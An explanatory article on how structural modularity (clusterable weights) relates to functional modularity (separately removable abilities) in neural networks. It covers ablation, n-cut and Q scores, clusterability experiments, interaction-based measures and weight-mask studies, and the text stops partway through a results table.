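# Structural versus Functional Modularity in Neural Networks

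## Separable parts and separable abilities

Modularity is the degree to which a neural network divides into relatively independent parts. Researchers use the word in two senses. A network is structurally modular if its connections form distinct groups. It is functionally modular if someone can remove one of its abilities, such as arithmetic, without impairing another, such as French.

*Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) reports that work on biological networks usually assumes, implicitly, that structural modularity suffices for functional modularity, and that this assumption has recently been challenged. The issue also matters for artificial networks, because a developer who wants to remove a dangerous skill from a model would like to find the parameters responsible, delete them, and be able to tell others that the skill is gone.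 Whether finding and deleting those parameters justifies that claim depends on how closely the network's wiring matches the division of its abilities.

### Neurons, weights and ablation

A neural network is a large calculation made of simple steps. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, describe the general scheme as simple units that pass activation to each other along weighted connections. Each unit, or neuron, takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds the results and, in most networks, applies a fixed function to the total. The number it then passes on is its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers. The input enters at the first layer, the answer leaves at the last, and the layers in between are called "hidden". The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters.

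Training starts with random weights. A computer runs the network on examples, measures how wrong its answers are, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times. Ordinary training rewards only correct answers, so it doesn't assign any neuron a function in advance. Finding out which neurons do what requires examining the trained network.

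The basic way to look for separable parts is ablation, which means switching off or replacing part of a network to see which behaviour changes. The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers study brain damage for the same purpose. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) applied it to two image-recognition networks and found that specific parts represented specific features of the images. They also found that some representations were redundant, which made the networks somewhat robust to damage.

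The simplest ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero. The neuron may never take this value in normal use, so the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that zeroing can introduce disruptions of its own. A common alternative is to substitute the neuron's average activation over many inputs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists two more methods, adding random noise and copying in the activation from a different input.

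### The two definitions

Structural modularity is the degree to which a network's parameters fall into blocks with strong connections within them and weak connections between them. A block is any named set of parameters, such as a layer or a cluster of neurons, regardless of its function. This definition depends only on the weights, so one can measure structural modularity without running the network. Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*, similarly define modularity as the property that lets one decompose a network into subnetworks based on its connections.

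Functional modularity is the degree to which different abilities depend on different parts of a network, so that someone can use, change or remove one ability without disturbing the others. Measuring it requires running the network, usually many times and with some parts disabled. The ability measured should be a capability, which is what the model can do across a range of tests of one kind of task, because a score on a single test can fall for reasons that have little to do with the skill.

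To state the functional definition more precisely, let Δ<sub>A</sub>(S) be the drop in performance on task A when an experimenter removes part S. Tasks A and B are separable if the network contains a part S<sub>A</sub> for which Δ<sub>A</sub>(S<sub>A</sub>) is large and Δ<sub>B</sub>(S<sub>A</sub>) is close to zero, and another part S<sub>B</sub> for which the reverse holds. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation, and Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, describe it as their field's gold standard for establishing modularity. One half of the pattern alone is weaker evidence, because performance on task B may survive the removal of S<sub>A</sub> simply because B is the easier task. Researchers must also choose what counts as "large" and "close to zero", which is one reason to treat modularity as a matter of degree.

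*Systemic neuropsychology* cites older work in which damage to distributed networks produced double dissociations, even though the networks had no separable components in any strong sense. This is a serious objection to inferring a self-contained module from a pair of lesions. It matters less when the aim is only to remove an ability, because selective loss is then the goal. But one successful pair of deletions is still little evidence of how the rest of the network is organized.

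The literature uses these terms more loosely. Kvalsund and Lepperød (2025), in *The Generalist Brain Module*, observe that AI research has no settled meaning for "module", and that most articles treat a module as both specialized and sparsely connected, which makes the link between function and structure part of the definition. Some papers also measure functional modularity by correlation. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025), for instance, computes its structural score from the weights and its functional score from which neurons are active together. This differs from functional modularity as defined above, because neurons can be active together without any ability depending on them.

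### What a functional module might be

The list of properties most useful here comes from Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, who trained small two-part networks to find out whether separate wiring leads to separate jobs. They start from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), as later writers refined it, and take from it four things that one might expect of a functional module:

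- It carries out a sub-function of its own, one piece of a more complex overall task.
- It is domain-specific, responding to and operating on only certain types of input.
- It is separately modifiable, so that damage to it does not affect the working of another module.
- It is informationally encapsulated, with restricted access to information outside itself.

This is an interpretation of Fodor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) gives his original list of nine features, which includes speed and automatic operation but not separate modifiability under that name. The closest feature is a characteristic pattern of breakdown, which the encyclopedia explains as the possibility of disabling one system with little or no effect on the others. Fodor required only that a module have most of the nine features to an appreciable degree, and he gave encapsulation the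 most weight. *From Action to Cognition* points out that he argued mainly for functional modularity and did not claim that a module's neural substrate must be confined to one area of the brain.

A system can have some of these properties without the others. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Peter Carruthers gives up both domain specificity and encapsulation in Fodor's strict sense but still speaks of modules, because he keeps the idea that each system can be damaged separately. A part can also respond to a narrow range of inputs yet serve more than one behaviour. Anderson and Finlay (2014), in *Allocating structure to function*, describe a single smell-sensing neuron in the worm *C. elegans* that can direct the animal towards or away from the same odour, depending on which signalling chemicals are present. So evidence that part of a network responds only to chemistry questions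 would not establish that deleting it removes the network's ability in chemistry and spares everything else. That requires separate modifiability, which only an intervention can test.

### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

Ablation can test whether a part is necessary or sufficient for a task. A part is necessary if the network can't do the task without it, and sufficient if it can do the task with everything else switched off. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses these as the standard tests of a circuit, a small set of components that researchers have picked out as responsible for some behaviour.

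The necessity test needs a control, since removing almost any large piece of a network does some harm. Li and Subramani therefore also remove a random set of components of the same number and type, drawn from outside the circuit, and define

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) ÷ accuracy of the intact model.

If a model scores 90% intact, 80% without the random set and 35% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is (80 − 35)/90, or 0.5. A circuit may have high necessity for addition only because the model needs it for every task. Li and Subramani therefore also test specificity by checking whether removing a task's own circuit hurts that task more than removing other tasks' circuits does.

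A part can be necessary for an ability but not sufficient, if other parts are also needed, or sufficient but not necessary, if another part can do the same job. The second case also arises in brain research. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* describes how researchers once hoped to find the necessary and sufficient regions for each task, but had to revise that hope because different neural systems can produce the same behaviour.

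The two tests can pick out different sets even for a single word of output. Oskin (2026) reports in the single-author preprint *Through the Looking Glass* that removing thirteen components from a small language model eliminated one of its predictions, while eight components were enough to produce it with every other component at that position in the text set to zero. Eight components chosen at random were never enough for any of the 115 predictions he tested. The selected eight were sufficient only in a limited sense, because the zeroing applied to one position and the model had processed the rest of the text normally.

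### Sum and difference

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how structural and functional modularity can differ. It receives two numbers, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, and has two tasks, computing their sum and computing their difference. For the inputs (3, 2), the correct answers are 5 and 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, the neurons only multiply and add.

Network 1 has two hidden units that copy the inputs, h<sub>1</sub> = x<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> = x<sub>2</sub>. Its outputs are h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub> and h<sub>1</sub> − h<sub>2</sub>. Network 2 does the work one step earlier. Its hidden units are x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>, and each feeds one output unchanged. The two networks give the same answers for every possible pair of inputs. They respond to damage quite differently:

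| Inputs (3, 2) | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Either network, intact | 5 | 1 |
| Network 1 without its first hidden unit | 2 | −2 |
| Network 1 without its second hidden unit | 3 | 3 |
| Network 2 without its first hidden unit | 0 | 1 |
| Network 2 without its second hidden unit | 5 | 0 |

In Network 1, each hidden unit is necessary for both tasks but sufficient for neither. Network 2 has a complete double dissociation, because the first unit is necessary and sufficient for the sum and irrelevant to the difference, and the reverse is true of the second unit.

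This is not visible in the unsigned wiring. Network 1 has two connections from inputs to hidden units and four from hidden units to outputs, while Network 2 has four and then two. Every weight is 1 or −1, so without the signs, each diagram is the other reversed. Any score computed from the unsigned, undirected graph must therefore be the same for both, including n-cut and Q, the usual measures of how well a network's weights fall into groups. Activity correlations do not distinguish the networks either. If the two inputs vary independently and by the same amount, the hidden units are uncorrelated in both networks.

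Béna and Goodman's properties are also split between the networks. The first unit of Network 1 responds to only one input and has no access to the other, so it looks domain-specific and encapsulated, yet removing it ruins both tasks. Each unit of Network 2 receives both inputs, but removing one ruins only one task.

Ablation can mislead, as two small changes to the example show. Suppose x<sub>1</sub> is 3 on average, and the experimenter replaces h<sub>1</sub> in Network 1 with this average instead of zero. For the inputs (3, 2), both answers stay correct, so h<sub>1</sub> appears to do nothing. For (7, 2), the network returns 5 and 1 instead of 9 and 5. Or suppose Network 2 has a duplicate of its first unit, and the sum output takes the larger of the two values. For (3, 2), deleting either copy leaves the sum at 5. Neither copy is necessary because each is sufficient, so the network can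 still add after one copy's parameters are removed.

One could reply that Network 1's tasks are also separable, but not along its neurons. Its two hidden activations can be plotted as a point on a plane, here (3, 2). This point is the sum of (2.5, 2.5), which lies along one diagonal, and (0.5, −0.5), which lies along the other. Removing the first component gives outputs of 0 and 1, and removing the second gives 5 and 0, the same results as for Network 2. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees therefore recovers the double dissociation.

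Saha and colleagues found the same thing in trained networks. They trained recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves over time, on eleven short cognitive tasks. They then tried to separate two tasks with nothing in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks with tanh activation functions, removing sets of neurons gave a double-dissociation score of 0.00. Removing directions found by rotation gave 0.37, and using a more flexible linear transformation gave 0.47. In networks with softplus activation functions, removing neurons gave 0.59, so whether abilities line up with neurons seems to depend partly on design details such as the activation function. They also report separable directions in vision and language models, but there they judged separation by which inputs landed near each other,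 and left testing how removing a direction affects behaviour to later work.

Whether this gives Network 1 separable parts depends on what counts as a part. An engineer can remove a direction from the activations but cannot delete it as a block. Taking the sum out of Network 1's hidden layer requires rewriting the weights into both hidden units, so that each receives half of one input minus half of the other. Cutting the two weights that lead to the sum output is easier, and would also stop the network from producing the sum without affecting the difference. But the hidden units would still hold 3 and 2, so restoring those two weights would bring the sum back. After the deletion in Network 2, the hidden layer carries only the difference, and no new output weights can recover the sum.

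## Clusterability: how far the weights fall into groups

Researchers measure structural modularity by turning a network into a graph, dividing its neurons into groups and scoring the division. Clusterability is how well the network scores. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) reports the broadest tests of it, on networks that classify images.

### From weights to a score

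Filan and colleagues represent a network as a graph in which every neuron is a node, including the inputs and outputs. Two neurons in adjacent layers share an edge if a non-zero weight connects them, and the edge's weight is the absolute value of that weight. The edges have no direction, and the graph leaves out the biases, the constants that neurons add to their summed inputs. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, the nodes are channels (the outputs of single filters), not individual neurons.

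Write A<sub>ij</sub> for the weight of the edge between neurons i and j, and d<sub>i</sub> for the degree of neuron i, which is the total weight of its edges. For a group of neurons X, let vol(X) be the sum of the degrees in the group and cut(X) the weight of the edges that leave it. The normalized cut, or n-cut, of a division into k groups is

n-cut = cut(X<sub>1</sub>)/vol(X<sub>1</sub>) + … + cut(X<sub>k</sub>)/vol(X<sub>k</sub>).

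Each term in the n-cut is the share of a group's connection weight that leads outside the group. An edge inside a group counts twice in vol(X), once from each end. Dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share of weight that leaves a group. With 12 equal groups chosen at random, about eleven twelfths of the weight would leave each group, giving an n-cut of about 11. Completely disconnected groups have an n-cut of 0.

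The other common score is Q, which *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) traces to the network scientists Newman and Girvan. If m is the total weight of all edges, then

Q = (1/2m) Σ (A<sub>ij</sub> − d<sub>i</sub>d<sub>j</sub>/2m),

where the sum runs over all pairs of neurons in the same group. The subtracted term is the weight one would expect between i and j if the edges were placed at random and every neuron kept its degree. Q can be negative, as *Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers* (2024) points out, and a large positive value means that the groups contain unusually many of the connections. A more clusterable network has a higher Q and a lower n-cut.

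The sum-and-difference networks each have six edges of weight 1, so they can be scored by hand. If one group contains x<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>1</sub> and the sum output, and the other contains the remaining three neurons, two edges lie inside each group and two run between the groups. Each group then has a volume of 6, and the n-cut is 2/6 + 2/6, or 0.67. No other division into two groups gives either network a lower n-cut. For Q, each group has 2/6 of the edge weight, compared with an expected (6/12)<sup>2</sup>, and the two differences add up to 0.17. Both networks get the same two scores, even though removing a hidden unit ruins only one task in Network 2 and both tasks in Network 1.

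### Finding the groups

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is computationally intractable for large graphs. Filan and colleagues therefore use normalized spectral clustering, which finds a good division without trying them all:

1. Form the graph Laplacian L = D − A, where D is a diagonal matrix of the degrees, and divide each row by that neuron's degree to get the normalized Laplacian, D<sup>−1</sup>L.
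2. Compute the k eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron, and a small eigenvalue means that strongly connected neurons receive similar numbers.
3. Treat the k numbers assigned to a neuron as its coordinates, so that every neuron becomes a point in k-dimensional space.
4. Group the points with k-means, an algorithm that places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.

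If a graph consists of k disconnected pieces, its k smallest eigenvalues are all 0 and the neurons of each piece land on a single point, so k-means can easily separate the pieces. In a trained network, the points are more spread out.

With k = 2, the first eigenvector has the same value for every neuron, so only the second separates them. In Network 1, its values are 1 for x<sub>1</sub>, 0.58 for h<sub>1</sub>, −1 for x<sub>2</sub> and −0.58 for h<sub>2</sub>. Both outputs are at 0 because each connects equally to both hidden units. In Network 2, both inputs are at 0 and the outputs are at opposite ends, each next to its own hidden unit. The coordinates therefore distinguish the two networks if the reader knows which nodes are the outputs, but the n-cut does not retain this difference.

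### Trained networks and their shuffles

Filan and colleagues call a network's n-cut its absolute clusterability. Any unevenness in the weights lowers the n-cut somewhat, even if the large weights are scattered at random, so they also measure relative clusterability. They randomly shuffle the weights within each layer of 50 copies of the trained network, cluster each copy, and compare its n-cut with the original's. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than every shuffled copy, its groups are not due only to its distribution of weights.

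Their main experiments used fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), each divided into 12 clusters. Before training, these networks had n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4, so about 86% of a typical cluster's connection weight led outside it. The researchers measured clusterability after ordinary training and again after pruning, which removed the smallest weights in stages until 90% were gone.

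They also varied the training method. Dropout switches off random neurons at each training step. L1 regularization penalizes weights in proportion to their absolute size, and L2 in proportion to their square. Each row below is an average over five networks trained on MNIST, with the average n-cut of their shuffles in brackets.

| Training | n-cut before pruning | n-cut after pruning | Networks below all 50 shuffles (before, after) |
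|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10.02 (10.17) | 8.88 (9.18) | 5 of 5, 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 (10.30) | 8.35 (9.25) | 5 of 5, 5 of 5 |
| L1 | 9.06 (6.50) | 10.06 (2.72) | 0 of 5, 0 of 5 |
| L2 | 9.64 (9.39) | 8.34 (8.60) | 1 of 5, 3 of 5 |

Pruning lowered the n-cut in every row except L1, and dropout lowered it further. Dropout's effect was surprising because, as *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), the study's predecessor, explains, one might expect dropout to reduce clusterability by discouraging neurons from relying on only a few others. The L1 networks were far less clusterable than shuffled versions of themselves. L1 regularization leaves many weights close to zero, and shuffling the rest probably isolates small groups of neurons by chance, which would explain the very low n-cuts in brackets.

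These differences are statistically clear but not large. Even at 8.35, about 70% of a typical cluster's connection weight crosses its boundary. The 2020 study, which used four clusters and 320 shuffles, describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Its results were weaker for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Without dropout, only one of ten networks was more clusterable than all its shuffles, and five were less clusterable than all of theirs. With dropout, nine of ten were more clusterable.

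The number of clusters matters too. Filan and colleagues got similar results with 4, 7 and 10 clusters, but with two, none of 40 pruned networks was significantly clusterable. A likely reason is that the best way to split a layered network in two is to separate the early layers from the late ones. Shuffling the weights within each layer doesn't change the total weight between layers, so trained and shuffled networks would score about the same on that split.

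### Convolutional networks

Filan and colleagues found less clusterability in small convolutional networks. Before training, these networks had an n-cut of 10.90 to 10.95, close to the 11 expected of a random division. When trained on MNIST without a penalty and then pruned, they reached 10.46, but their shuffles averaged 10.03. L2 regularization had the opposite effect to the one it had in fully connected networks. Before pruning, each of the ten L2 networks across the two datasets was more clusterable than all of its shuffles, but after pruning none was. On MNIST, the L2 networks had an average n-cut of 8.05 before pruning, against 10.25 for their shuffles.

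The researchers then trained VGG, a larger convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Only one of 25 unpruned networks had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. After pruning, nine of the ten networks trained with dropout did, but none of the 15 trained without it did. People usually train VGG with dropout but don't prune it, so they don't normally use the clusterable versions.

Six published models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, gave more consistent results. Each was more clusterable than at least 99 of its 100 shuffles, but mostly by a small margin. ResNet-50, for example, had an n-cut of 4.125, while its shuffles averaged 4.185. Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut, 2.906, which Filan and colleagues attribute to its already modular design. Its shuffles averaged 2.938, so nearly all of its clusterability comes from the connections its designers chose rather than from training.

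### Does the task produce the groups?

If clusters form because different parts of a network compute different things, then a task with independent pieces should produce more clusters. Filan and colleagues tested this with "halves" datasets, in which each image is two narrow pictures side by side. In one version, both pictures belong to the same class, and the network has to name it. In the other, the pictures are chosen independently, and the network has to give the last digit of the sum of their class numbers. The second task favours processing the halves separately before combining the results.

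The prediction held for relative clusterability. After pruning, all ten networks trained on independent halves were more clusterable than all of their shuffled versions, compared with seven of the ten trained on matching halves. The results for absolute clusterability, where a lower n-cut means more clusterable, were inconsistent. Independent halves gave a lower n-cut than matching halves on MNIST (8.46 against 8.92) but a higher one on Fashion-MNIST (8.64 against 8.45).

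For convolutional networks, the researchers made "stack" datasets, which put the two pictures in separate input channels. Networks trained on independent pictures were slightly more clusterable than those trained on matching pictures. Before pruning, four of the ten networks trained on independent pictures had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffled versions, compared with none of the ten trained on matching pictures. After pruning, no network in either group did.

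They also trained fully connected networks to compute 512 polynomials built from the same few terms, such as x<sup>2</sup>y, which a network could calculate separately and combine at the end. After pruning, the networks' n-cut averaged 8.01, well below the average of 9.30 for their shuffled versions.

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form because different regions handle different types of input. They mixed MNIST with a dataset in which the task is to count vertical lines, and expected networks trained on the mixture to be more clusterable than networks trained on either part. But without dropout, networks trained on the mixture were less clusterable than those trained on lines alone. The n-cut was 8.88 for digits, 7.36 for lines, and 7.96 or 8.26 for the mixture, depending on how they combined the labels. The researchers warn that the lines dataset is artificial, so this is weak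 evidence about other mixtures.

Networks trained on random images with random labels became clusterable only when they learned the labels. With 60,000 images, they could not learn the labels, and after pruning they were no more clusterable than their shuffles. With 3,000 images and no dropout, they memorized every label, and all ten networks were more clusterable than all their shuffles. Their average n-cut was 8.75, slightly lower than the 8.88 for real digits. Training steps alone therefore don't create the clusters. But random labels have no natural subtasks, so a network can be clusterable without having divided its task into meaningful parts.

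### Making networks more clusterable

Filan and colleagues tried two ways to raise clusterability during training. One adds a penalty on the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian. The Cheeger inequality links small eigenvalues to graphs that are easy to divide. They could calculate how each weight affects each eigenvalue, so ordinary training could reduce the penalty. They tested the penalty on small networks trained on MNIST images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels.

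With the penalty and pruning, the n-cut fell from 7.11 to 5.51, and seven of ten networks were more clusterable than all their shuffles, up from four. Test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Without pruning, the penalty did not reduce accuracy, but the networks' n-cut averaged 8.93, higher than their shuffles' 8.14. The penalty had changed the distribution of weights so that even random arrangements of them were clusterable.

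The other method acts only once, before training. It randomly assigns each hidden neuron one of ten tags, multiplies the weights between differently tagged neurons by 0.6, and multiplies those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, which keeps the average absolute weight the same. After normal training and pruning on MNIST, the n-cut was 5.75 instead of 8.88, with no loss of accuracy. The method worked much less well on convolutional networks. After pruning, none of the 15 initialized this way was more clusterable than all its shuffles.

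The size of the improvement in fully connected networks reveals little about function, because the tags were random. Training evidently preserved the groups it was given, and a low n-cut can't show whether those groups took on separate functions. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) includes some tests of what happens when clusters are disabled, but it warns that it provides almost no understanding of the clusters' specific functions, and that overestimating such methods could create false assurance about a system's safety.

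### What the weights leave out

A score based only on weights doesn't depend on which inputs the network receives or which neurons activate. Large weights therefore count in full even when they come from a neuron that never activates, or when their effects cancel each other.

Discarding the signs is easier to correct. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses a directed version of Q that adds the excess of positive weight inside groups and subtracts the excess of negative weight. For the grouping used above, this signed score does not distinguish the sum-and-difference networks. Both score 0.08 because Network 2 has the connections of Network 1 in reverse, with the same signs.

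Rescaling is a more serious problem. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights into such a neuron by a positive number c, and dividing all the weights out of it by c, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The same is true of the simpler neurons in the example. Multiplying the weights into both hidden units of Network 1 by 10, and dividing the outgoing weights by 10, lowers the n-cut for the same two groups from 0.67 to 0.02. The same change to Network 2 raises its n-cut to 0.995.

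Filan and colleagues recognized that their eigenvalue penalty would encourage this kind of empty improvement, so when training with it they rescaled each hidden neuron after every step to give its incoming weights, including the bias, a length (the square root of the sum of their squares) of √2. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) similarly rescales each neuron's incoming weights to length 1 before clustering. It also uses the largest gap between successive eigenvalues as a sign of modular structure.

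A fixed scale makes scores comparable, but it doesn't make them reflect functional modularity. Under the √2 rule, Network 2 keeps its n-cut of 0.67, while Network 1's drops to 0.50. Network 1 now has the better score, even though each of its hidden units serves both tasks.

Nearly disconnected groups can also make the n-cut misleading. Suppose a network consists of eleven pairs of neurons, each pair connected to nothing else, and one large group containing all the other neurons. With 12 clusters, its n-cut is 0, even though almost the whole network is in one group. Filan and colleagues sometimes found n-cuts near zero in networks trained with L2 regularization, apparently because small groups had become detached. They retrained those networks until the n-cut was clearly above zero. This was reasonable because the low scores did not describe most of the network, but the L2 results therefore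 exclude some runs.

Standard clustering methods also ignore the layered design of neural networks. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) found that the Louvain algorithm, which searches for groups with a high Q, often produced groups that spanned too few layers to cover a computation from input to output. They studied small networks trained to move around a grid, with a penalty on long connections, and scored the groups on isolation and correlation alignment. Isolation is the share of a group's connection weight that stays inside it. Correlation alignment compares the groups found from the weights with groups found from the correlations between neurons' activations.

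Their revised algorithm starts from Louvain's groups and merges neighbouring ones whenever that raises the sum of the two scores. Merging increased average isolation by 16.8% and alignment by 33.7%. Some increase was inevitable, because the algorithm chooses merges by these same scores. Alignment uses data, but correlated activity is not evidence that removing a group would affect only one ability, as the sum-and-difference example showed. Soligo and colleagues also changed weights directly to see what the groups did, which is a stronger test.

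### Measuring interactions instead of weights

Rescaling is one example of degeneracy, where many different parameter settings produce the same function. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) identifies other sources of it, such as neurons whose activations are combinations of one another, or ReLU neurons that switch on for exactly the same inputs. The paper proposes describing a network in a way that stays the same across these equivalent settings, and looking for modules in that description.

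They also give a reason to expect modules. A network has a kind of freedom when its parameters can change without altering its behaviour. If two modules do not interact, changing one does not affect the freedom in the other, so the total is at least the sum of the two. Interaction can remove some of this freedom. If the error is w<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>w<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>, for example, either weight can move away from zero while the other stays there, but moving both raises the error. According to singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of error landscapes, training favours solutions with more freedom, so other things being equal it should favour modular ones. The researchers acknowledge that the argument could fail if non-modular solutions are far more common or have more freedom for some other reason.

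The argument leads to a different way of adding up connections between modules. A connection of weight w counts as log(w/√ε), where ε is the largest change in behaviour one is willing to ignore, and any connection below √ε counts as zero. If ε is 0.0001, √ε is 0.01, so two connections of 0.1 count as log 10 each and log 100 together, the same as a single connection of 1. In an n-cut, the two together would contribute only a fifth as much as the single one. The logarithmic rule therefore favours divisions in which modules are linked by few connections, even if those connections are strong. Bushnaq and colleagues call it a rough starting guess, because it assumes that the connections constrain the network independently.

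Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested the approach in a companion paper, *The Local Interaction Basis*. They replaced neurons with directions in each layer's activations, which they chose by running the network on data. They dropped directions that had no effect on the next layer and rotated the rest to make the interactions between layers as sparse as possible. They then estimated how strongly each direction influenced those in the next layer, took the logarithms of these estimates, and searched for the grouping with the highest Q.

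The researchers first tried this on five small models trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Such models typically solve the task with waves of a few different frequencies, so each frequency should form its own module. After tuning a setting of the algorithm, the researchers found groups that mostly matched the frequencies in one model, which they say they cherry-picked. The groups in the other models were less clear, and they conclude that the method does not reliably find modules.

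Bushnaq and colleagues found no evidence of modularity in two small language models, GPT2-small and TinyStories-1M. They could remove 80 to 95% of the interactions in GPT2-small, but only by allowing what they call a relatively large increase in its prediction error, and the interactions in its main processing layers were too dense to interpret easily. They suspect that language models represent more features than a layer has dimensions. Their method does not allow for this, so the negative result may be due more to the method than to the models.

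A description that ignores arbitrary choices of parameters also has a drawback for anyone who wants to delete some of those parameters. The *interaction basis* in the degeneracy paper is designed to stay the same under any invertible linear change to a layer's activations. Networks 1 and 2 differ only by such a change, so no score computed in this basis can distinguish them. Such a score could correctly show that the sum and the difference are separate computations in both networks, but not that deleting a hidden unit separates them only in Network 2.

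## Specialization and reuse: how far tasks use separate weights

Scores computed from the weights alone could not distinguish the two sum-and-difference networks, because they don't depend on the tasks. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) instead identified the individual weights that a trained network needs for one part of its job, then checked how many of those weights it also needs for another part. They studied weights rather than neurons because two tasks can use the same neuron but different weights.

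### Learning a mask

Their tool is the weight mask, a learned choice of which frozen weights to keep. The procedure has six steps:

1. Train the network on the full task until it makes almost no errors, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight an adjustable number l, and keep the weight with probability σ(l) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−l</sup>). At the start, this probability is 0.9.
3. Run the network on examples of one subtask, such as addition. Each time, decide at random whether to keep each weight, using these probabilities, and set the others to zero.
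4. Adjust the values of l to reduce the error on the subtask plus a penalty, α times the sum of all the l's. The penalty pushes down the probability of every weight that the subtask can do without.
5. At the end, keep the weights whose probability is above 0.5. This is the subtask's mask.
6. Test the network on every subtask, first with only the mask's weights and then with the inverse mask, which removes those weights and keeps the rest.

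Step 4 needs a workaround because a yes-or-no decision has no slope for training to follow. Csordás and colleagues draw two random numbers between 0 and 1, U<sub>1</sub> and U<sub>2</sub>, and compute s = σ(l − log(log U<sub>1</sub>/log U<sub>2</sub>)). They keep the weight if s is above 0.5, which happens with probability σ(l). The network uses the yes-or-no decision to compute its answer, but training uses the slope of s to adjust l. They avoid fractional masks because those could rescale the weights and create a function that the network didn't have.

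The result depends on α, the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is too weak, the masks keep unnecessary weights, and the subtasks appear to share more than they do. If it is too strong, the masks remove weights that matter. The researchers set α by training a mask on the full task, raising the penalty until accuracy starts to fall and then lowering it until the masked network has, for example, more than 95% of its original accuracy.

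### Two measures of overlap

If A and B are the sets of weights kept by two masks, then

intersection over union (IoU) = weights in both ÷ weights in either

intersection over minimum (IoMin) = weights in both ÷ weights in the smaller set.

The IoU and IoMin are both 0 if the masks share no weights and 1 if the masks are identical. In Network 1 of the earlier example, the sum needs four of the six weights, two that lead into the hidden units and two that lead to its own output. The difference also needs the first two, along with the remaining two, so the IoU is 2/6, or 0.33, and the IoMin is 2/4, or 0.5. In Network 2, each task needs three weights of its own, so both measures are 0.

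IoU and IoMin diverge when one task needs many more weights than the other. Suppose addition uses 100 weights, multiplication uses 380, and 60 belong to both. The IoU is 60/420, or 0.14, while the IoMin is 60/100, or 0.6. If multiplication used all of addition's weights, the IoMin would be 1, but the IoU would be only 0.26.

Nobody knows how much overlap to expect in a well-organized network, so Csordás and colleagues rely on overlap as little as possible and look mainly at accuracy after removing a mask's weights. But this test, which applies the inverse mask, gives a clear answer only when the tasks use entirely separate weights. In Network 1, the inverse of the sum's mask removes the weights into both hidden units, so the network can no longer compute the difference either, although removing fewer weights would have preserved it.

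### Addition, multiplication and addition again

The study distinguishes specialization from reuse. A network specializes if it uses different weights for very different functions, and it reuses weights if it performs the same function with the same weights wherever that function is needed. Both properties matter for deleting an ability, because the deletion damages other abilities if the network doesn't specialize, and it may leave other copies of the ability in place if the network doesn't reuse weights.

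To test specialization, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and output the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output neurons, and an extra input specified which operation to perform. This setup encourages networks to share weights between the operations, so any separation has to come from the difference between the operations.

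In the test of reuse, the networks received four numbers and had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate input and output neurons for each sum. Both sums used the same operation and range of numbers, so a single adder in the hidden layers could have computed both.

The researchers tested feedforward networks, which pass activations in one direction only, and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what they retain. The feedforward networks handled the two sums in separate passes, because one adder can't process both at once. The table below shows the percentage of correct answers on each task. The first and second tasks are either addition and multiplication, or a + b and c + d. The intact networks scored 100% throughout, and guessing would give about 1%.

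| Network and task tested | First task's mask | Its inverse | Second task's mask | Its inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, addition | 100 | 13 | 1 | 20 |
| Feedforward, multiplication | 0 | 69 | 100 | 17 |
| LSTM, addition | 100 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| LSTM, multiplication | 3 | 6 | 100 | 2 |
| Feedforward, a + b | 100 | 20 | 1 | 92 |
| Feedforward, c + d | 1 | 94 | 100 | 21 |
| LSTM, a + b | 100 | 2 | 1 | 99 |
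| LSTM, c + d | 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 |

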